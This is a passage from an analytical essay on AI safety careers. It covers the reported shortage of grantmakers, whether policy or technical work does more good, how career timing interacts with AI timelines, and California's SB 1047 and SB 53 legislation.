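In May 2026, Muehlhauser and the blogger Scott Alexander argued about a case of heavy competition alongside a reported shortage of grantmakers. Muehlhauser wrote that Coefficient Giving expected to direct about $1 billion from Good Ventures to AI projects that year, and that dozens of philanthropists hoped to put tens of billions into AI safety and governance over the next several years. He said too few people could find and check projects worth funding, and that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and perhaps more than $100 million.

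He also said that when a strong candidate declined an offer, the usual result was one fewer grantmaker, and the money went unspent for another year. Coefficient Giving regularly ended hiring rounds with fewer recruits than planned, and it had just extended a deadline because too few people had applied. If there is no acceptable runner-up, nearly all the good done by the person who takes the job would not have happened otherwise.

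Part of the shortage came from a change in strategy. Muehlhauser's staff had begun to spend less time on unsolicited proposals and more on identifying gaps, finding people to found organisations to fill them and helping those people start. The new approach takes far more staff time per dollar, and they had closed one open call for proposals to free up time for it.

Alexander replied that Hazell had earlier told him the shortage was of fairly senior people, with perhaps six or more years of work experience. He argued that advertisements should say this if it was true, because otherwise organisations announce a desperate need, thousands of clever people put effort into applying, and employers answer "Oh no, not any of you guys". He had stopped urging friends to apply for this reason.

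Alexander also doubted that money had to go unspent. He named five organisations that he thought could use an extra $10 million well, including the AI testing groups METR and Apollo Research. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another donor, hires people, sometimes including Alexander, for a month or two to give away millions of dollars. He argued that either such grantmaking is fairly easy, in which case Coefficient Giving could do it too, or it is hard and the fund is doing harm.

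Muehlhauser partly disagreed with Hazell's remark. He said that specialist and senior posts did need experience, but that general grantmaking often suited people straight out of university, and he named four colleagues who had started that way. But he said his team could absorb only so many beginners before it needed more experienced managers. Hazell added that he had been unclear, and that junior people could do the job but being bright was not enough.

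Discussing the five organisations, Muehlhauser said a good group might still lack money because it wants to depend less on one donor, its next project falls below Coefficient Giving's standard, or its request is awaiting review. He thought the Survival and Flourishing Fund mostly responded to applications, which takes less time and background knowledge than creating new organisations.

His point about managers explains how there can be too many beginners and too few staff at the same time. If each manager can train four recruits and already has four, another recruit adds almost nothing, but another manager makes room for four more. One commenter concluded that Coefficient Giving should hire more managers. Others asked why it did not lower its standards, given the harm of leaving millions unspent. Muehlhauser had said that weak hires use up managers' time, but he did not show that this did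 more harm than delaying grants.

The reader who had extrapolated the headcount to 1,400 also argued that grantmakers did not seem to be in short supply, since about 50 worked full-time, or one for every 28 people in AI safety. The Coefficient Giving grantmaker who disputed the headcount also disputed this ratio, because much of the job is bringing new people into the field. It would be better to compare grantmakers with everyone who could work on AI safety if someone funded them, but nobody knows that number. Another commenter, Aaron Scher, wanted evidence that searching for founders works before accepting that the field needs more people to do it.

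In June a commenter posted what appeared to be Coefficient Giving's rejection email for these jobs, which reported more than 1,500 applications. That number does not prove the commenter's claim that the shortage was imaginary, since the jobs covered biosecurity as well as AI and most applicants may have been unsuitable. But it does mean that most readers of Muehlhauser's appeal would probably have been rejected if they had applied.

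Most of the people who report a shortage are also recruiting. Muehlhauser, Hazell, Garfinkel and Zwetsloot all had jobs, grants or fellowships to fill. MacKinlay points out that organisations that encourage people to apply do not bear the losses when those people fail. But recruiters see applications that outsiders do not, so their testimony deserves some weight. Their willingness to leave jobs unfilled is better evidence than their appeals for applicants, because an unfilled job hurts the employer. Still, a job may stay unfilled because good candidates are scarce or because the employer's standard is too high. Employers could help settle the matter by reporting how much better the lowest-ranked person they hired was than the highest-ranked person they rejected.

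### Senior staff, state governments and legislation

The most often reported gap is a shortage of experienced people. Brundage (2024), in *FAQs and General Advice on AI Policy Careers*, reported too few senior researchers who could work independently and mentor others, and too many junior ones who needed supervision. He was then at OpenAI and described this as an anecdotal impression. He meant that there were too many junior applicants for the available jobs, and he still thought the world needed a bigger field. He attributed the shortage to the field's youth, since experience takes years to build and governments were competing for the same few people.

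Some programmes now recruit people to fill this gap. Horizon has opened an AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which Binghamton University advertised to people with government or policy experience who could start in the executive branch as soon as possible. GovAI also went ahead with its trial track for people who are not traditional researchers. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* offers projects from partners that have included the UK's AI Security Institute. Its three months of training cannot replace a decade of experience.

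Competition also varies between parts of government. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* describes White House posts as among the hardest to get and congressional committee jobs as more competitive than jobs with individual members. It says state roles are "less competitive and the field is less saturated", but gives no vacancy or application figures for them. States also pass laws faster than Congress, and the guide recommends California, New York, Texas, Florida and Washington above all. However, federal law could override state policy, which lowers the expected value of a state job even if few people want it.

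The guide adds that putting ideas into practice, including drafting language that holds up, is often a bigger bottleneck than coming up with them. In the Rethink Priorities survey, Dickens similarly recommended writing legislation on catastrophic AI risk and talking to policymakers about it, because most of the money and people in AI safety policy go to research. He cited an estimate from LinkedIn data that the field has three governance researchers for every advocate. McAleese's table is roughly consistent with this, since organisations he labelled as advocacy groups employ 79 of the 489 people in it.

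Dickens thinks further policy research has diminishing returns, and that research takes effect too slowly if transformative AI may be only a few years away. He spent three months on the survey, has no background in policy and expects that there is important work he does not know about. Bill drafting is especially easy to miss, because much of it happens inside legislators' offices, where the people who write a bill seldom put their names on it.

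## Is policy work less tractable than technical work?

Headcounts don't show which field has the higher k, the formula's term for importance and tractability. 80,000 Hours ranked technical research above governance until August 2024. Detailed arguments for that ranking are hard to find. Most are in forum posts and comments, and one of the fullest reached a conclusion that its author has since withdrawn.

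### The argument for technical research first

In *(Even) More Early-Career EAs Should Try AI Safety Technical Research*, Trevor Levin, posting as tlevin (2022), urged people to try technical research for a few months before settling on another path. He reasoned that careers differ enormously in impact and that people rarely know whether they could be very good at something until they try it, so they should start with the career that would do the most good if they excelled at it. He thought that was technical research, because policy work helps only if technical researchers eventually solve the problem. He added that if technical work is more than ten times as valuable as policy work, increasing it by 0.01% does more good than increasing policy work by 0.1%, though he did not try to show that ten was the right number.

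A simple model shows when his argument holds. Suppose a good outcome requires both a technical solution, with probability p, and policies that make developers use it, with probability q, so that the chance of success is pq. If p is 0.2 and q is 0.5, raising p by one percentage point adds 0.5 points to the chance of success, while raising q by the same amount adds only 0.2. Pessimism about technical research is then a reason to do it, provided that a worker can move either probability by the same amount. But if policy can also slow AI development and give researchers more time, it raises p too.

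Leopold Aschenbrenner, in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023), accepted that governance could help. He counted testing models for dangerous abilities as governance work, because it "helps us buy time" without trying to solve the technical problem directly. He was enthusiastic about these tests, so his post supports more alignment research without dismissing governance. *Building technology to drive AI governance* adds that technical work inside companies does little to change the incentives that drive AI development. As a third option, it suggests that engineers build technology that helps outsiders govern AI.

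In May 2023 Levin reversed his advice. He now thought most people early in their careers should try to contribute to governance, unless they had outstanding research talent or were a very strong fit for something else. He stood by much of his earlier reasoning, but governance seemed more tractable to him than before, and alignment research less tractable.

### Why MIRI and 80,000 Hours changed their priorities

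The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest alignment organisations, reached a similar view but was much more pessimistic. MIRI (2024) announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. Its leaders had concluded in 2020 that the research programme they began in 2017 had "largely failed", and they now thought the whole field was very unlikely to make enough progress in time to prevent human extinction.

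Politicians and the public had taken the danger of AI more seriously than MIRI expected. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, opened a 2023 Senate forum by asking participants how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was. MIRI wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. If governments would not agree, it wanted them at least to build the legal and technical means to stop a dangerous project later.

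MIRI judged alignment research less tractable than policy work, but it called its policy efforts "very unlikely to save us" and considered every other plan it knew of even less likely to work. Someone who thinks alignment research is going reasonably well has little reason to follow MIRI. MIRI's argument for seeking a worldwide halt also doesn't establish that an ordinary job on a congressional committee does much good.

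Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, dissented in a footnote. She thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term, and she expected more from persuading decision-makers at AI companies than from substantial regulation in the next one to three years. In December 2024, a colleague wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that MIRI still did some alignment research, but "much less than before", and that it had set up a technical governance team.

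80,000 Hours wrote in *Updates to our research about AI risk and careers* (2024) that it moved governance to first place partly because governments looked readier to act, the number of jobs was growing quickly, and the industry had begun to resist safety rules. Technical experts had also found ways to contribute to policy, such as designing tests for dangerous abilities or rules on access to computing power. Good policy could reduce dangers that alignment research does not address, such as people using AI to make biological weapons. Even a technical breakthrough would probably need rules to make every company apply it.

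The last of these reasons directly answers Levin's original argument. The growth in jobs shows that newcomers can find work, but not that the work is effective. 80,000 Hours also noted that many people with technical talent were choosing governance, which is useful evidence only if those people had good reasons. It disclosed that Open Philanthropy was its largest funder.

The order was the same in September 2025, when 80,000 Hours still ranked its top paths by expected impact for someone equally suited to each. By June 2026, its *Top career paths* no longer ranked them. It labelled some paths a "key bottleneck", including technical governance, grantmaking and US electoral politics, but did not give that label to technical safety research or policy work in the US government.

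### Does anyone know which policies help?

In 2021, Muehlhauser complained that even veterans of the field disagreed about which goals would reduce risk. 80,000 Hours' *How to pursue a career in AI governance and coordination* later reported that much uncertainty remained, though parts of the field might be converging on some ideas. By 2024, the organization had listed several such ideas, including security standards, clearer liability law, and a requirement that companies make a documented case that a model is safe before deploying it.

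But listing proposals does not show which of them will work. 80,000 Hours cites US drug policy as a warning. Congress passed major laws against the opioid epidemic in 2016 and 2018, mostly aimed at prescriptions, but deaths kept rising through 2022 because illegally made fentanyl had become the main threat. AI may change faster than the drug market did. The organisation replies that government needs capable people to implement regulation well. This addresses a shortage of competent officials better than it addresses Muehlhauser's argument, because a harmful policy does more harm when it is implemented well.

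Technical researchers can also work for years without knowing whether they are making progress. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, John Wentworth (2024) imagines two new researchers. Alice studies a hard problem for a few months, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere and moves to technical governance. Bob produces small, tangible results on another problem and wrongly believes he is making progress. If Wentworth is right that this is common, both technical and policy work are less tractable because it is hard to tell what helps, and some of the people who leave technical research are those who understood its difficulties best.

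### Whether influence can come in time

A policy career usually starts with junior jobs, and advanced AI may arrive before the person reaches a senior one. Levin estimated in 2022 that delaying a policy career by a year would reduce its lifetime impact by 10–20%. He assumed that AI would arrive in about 20 years and that four promotions in that time would each roughly triple a person's impact, so someone who started a year late would lose their most productive year. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, replied that the date was uncertain. Assuming a 5% chance of AI arriving each year and productivity growing 30% a year up to a hundredfold gain, he estimated the loss at 6.6%. A year of training would then be worthwhile if it made someone about 7% more productive afterwards.

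By May 2026 Todd thought the date might be much closer. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said AI companies might automate their own research within a couple of years, shortages of computing power might delay this until the early 2030s, or progress might stall for decades. He cited Jack Clark of Anthropic, who put the chance of automated AI research by the end of 2028 at 60%.

Todd said young people should generally aim at the middle scenario, because someone who had spent ten years rising through government might be able to help 10 or 100 times as much as a new graduate. He said established people could concentrate on the shortest scenario, since they have less to gain from further preparation.

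How far this holds depends on which of Todd's multipliers is right. Let h be the chance in any year that AI advances so far that an official's work no longer matters. If ten years of experience make someone ten times as influential, a year's work a decade from now is worth 10(1 − h)¹⁰ times a year's work today. The later year is worth more if h is below about 21%. If experience makes someone 100 times as influential, the threshold rises to about 37%. Clark's forecast implies an h of about 29%, assuming that the risk is constant and that officials' work stops mattering once AI research is automated. At that rate, the later year is worth more only with the larger multiplier, and Todd offered both multipliers only as rough guesses. The calculation also leaves out his expectation that each person's leverage will fall as more people work on AI.

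Some people can be useful sooner. 80,000 Hours argues that elected officials and agency heads often defer to experts, so even fairly junior staff can make a big difference. But it generally advises against starting in a low-level civil service job, because promotion takes too long. It describes a different route, which starts in the office of a member of Congress who is active on AI and leads to a committee that writes legislation. Todd said people could move into policy jobs within a couple of months, even without a background in AI. That may be true of some jobs, but the fellowships that lead to them reject most applicants.

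### Elections and parties

A new president can quickly undo policy work. Donald Trump repealed Joe Biden's AI safety orders, lifted export controls on AI chips and threatened to sue states that regulated AI, according to The Week's *AI*. International commitments also weakened. The G7 countries agreed on a voluntary code for AI developers in 2023, but a statement they issued in 2025 dealt almost entirely with AI's benefits, according to Lawfare, which names the Trump administration as the chief force behind a wider shift in this direction.

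The administration then changed course, and by June 2026 it was considering an order to set up a working group on AI oversight. Even before then, the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* notes, the administration had kept some of Biden's policies on high-risk uses of AI. By September, according to McDaniel's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026), members of Congress were more willing to regulate AI development, though legislation might still take a long time.

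Transformer's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested* recommends using quiet periods to draft rules that officials could adopt after an AI accident or a startling advance. This makes the work less dependent on one election, but the people drafting the rules may wait years for a chance to use them. They may also find it harder to get a hearing than early advocates did. Leicht argues in *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This* that those advocates gained influence because policymakers urgently wanted someone to explain AI to them. Policymakers now know more, so explaining AI no longer gets advisers as much attention for their own proposals.

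Partisanship also restricts individual careers. 80,000 Hours warns that each job in Congress is almost always tied to one party, and that even a past donation to one party can shut someone out of work for the other. Political appointees have more influence than career civil servants but leave when the administration changes. Technical researchers face less of this, because an election can't undo a published method for detecting deception in a model, although a company can decline to use it.

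### Mistakes that last

80,000 Hours considers government riskier than most other governance work, because a harmful policy is much harder to reverse than a bad think-tank report or a company's practice. It lists three ways to do harm by accident: tying AI safety to one political camp, which makes it easier for opponents to dismiss; giving the impression that the risks are under control when they are not; and suppressing technology that would have been extremely beneficial. It advises people to rule out actions that could go very badly, get training before taking on much responsibility, and learn from those with experience.

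This objection is in tension with the one about elections. If a new government can easily undo good policies, it can undo bad ones too. How easily depends on the kind of measure. A president can cancel an executive order alone, but repealing a federal statute usually takes majorities in both houses and the president's consent. Work on statutes is therefore less likely to be undone after an election than work on executive orders, but its mistakes are also more likely to last.

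Technical work can also do lasting harm, because nobody can take back a technique that makes models more capable once a company has published it. 80,000 Hours sees a real danger that most jobs at the leading AI companies speed up progress before adequate safeguards exist. It thinks safety research at these companies is much more likely to be beneficial, though this isn't certain.

### California's two attempts

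A California bill shows what policy staff can achieve and how hard it is to tell how much of the result is due to them. In 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write a safety plan, build in a way to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. The state's attorney general could have sued them over severe harm. Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security Action California. When it reached the governor, 80,000 Hours published an interview in which Nathan Calvin, the Action Fund's senior policy counsel, argued for it.

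OpenAI, Meta and other companies opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. He also asked a group of academics to advise on rules for advanced models. In their final report, published in June 2025, they favoured public disclosure, reporting of accidents and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener rewrote his next bill, SB 53, to follow the report, and Newsom signed the bill that September.

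SB 53 makes large AI developers publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state, and protect employees who raise concerns. Each violation can cost a company up to $1 million. The law does not require outside audits or a way to shut models down. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed, and several leading companies had already published safety frameworks voluntarily, so much of the law's immediate effect was to stop companies from abandoning or ignoring their promises.

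Encode and Economic Security Action California sponsored both bills, and Calvin had moved to Encode by the time of the second, so experience from the failed campaign carried over to the successful one. SB 1047 also led Newsom to commission the report that SB 53 drew on. But Wiener chose to try again, the academics supplied the approach, and the companies found the weaker bill easier to accept. Nobody can say how much of the result would have happened without the sponsors' staff, let alone what one more employee would have added. The case is good evidence that advocates can help pass a law within two years, but it provides little evidence about how much such a law reduces the risk of catastrophe.

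SB 53 could still prove temporary. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that Trump warned states in December 2025 not to regulate AI, but that six months later they were increasingly doing so. An executive order cannot by itself repeal a state law. Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* reported that by late October 2026 Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law and Colorado's rules were being fought over in court. SB 53 therefore appears to have survived so far.

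The clearest threat to SB 53 is a draft bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June. It would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. That would probably suspend much of SB 53, but the bill would also require large developers across the country to address and disclose catastrophic risks, a duty similar to SB 53's. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group criticized the draft for doing too little about the dangers of advanced AI.
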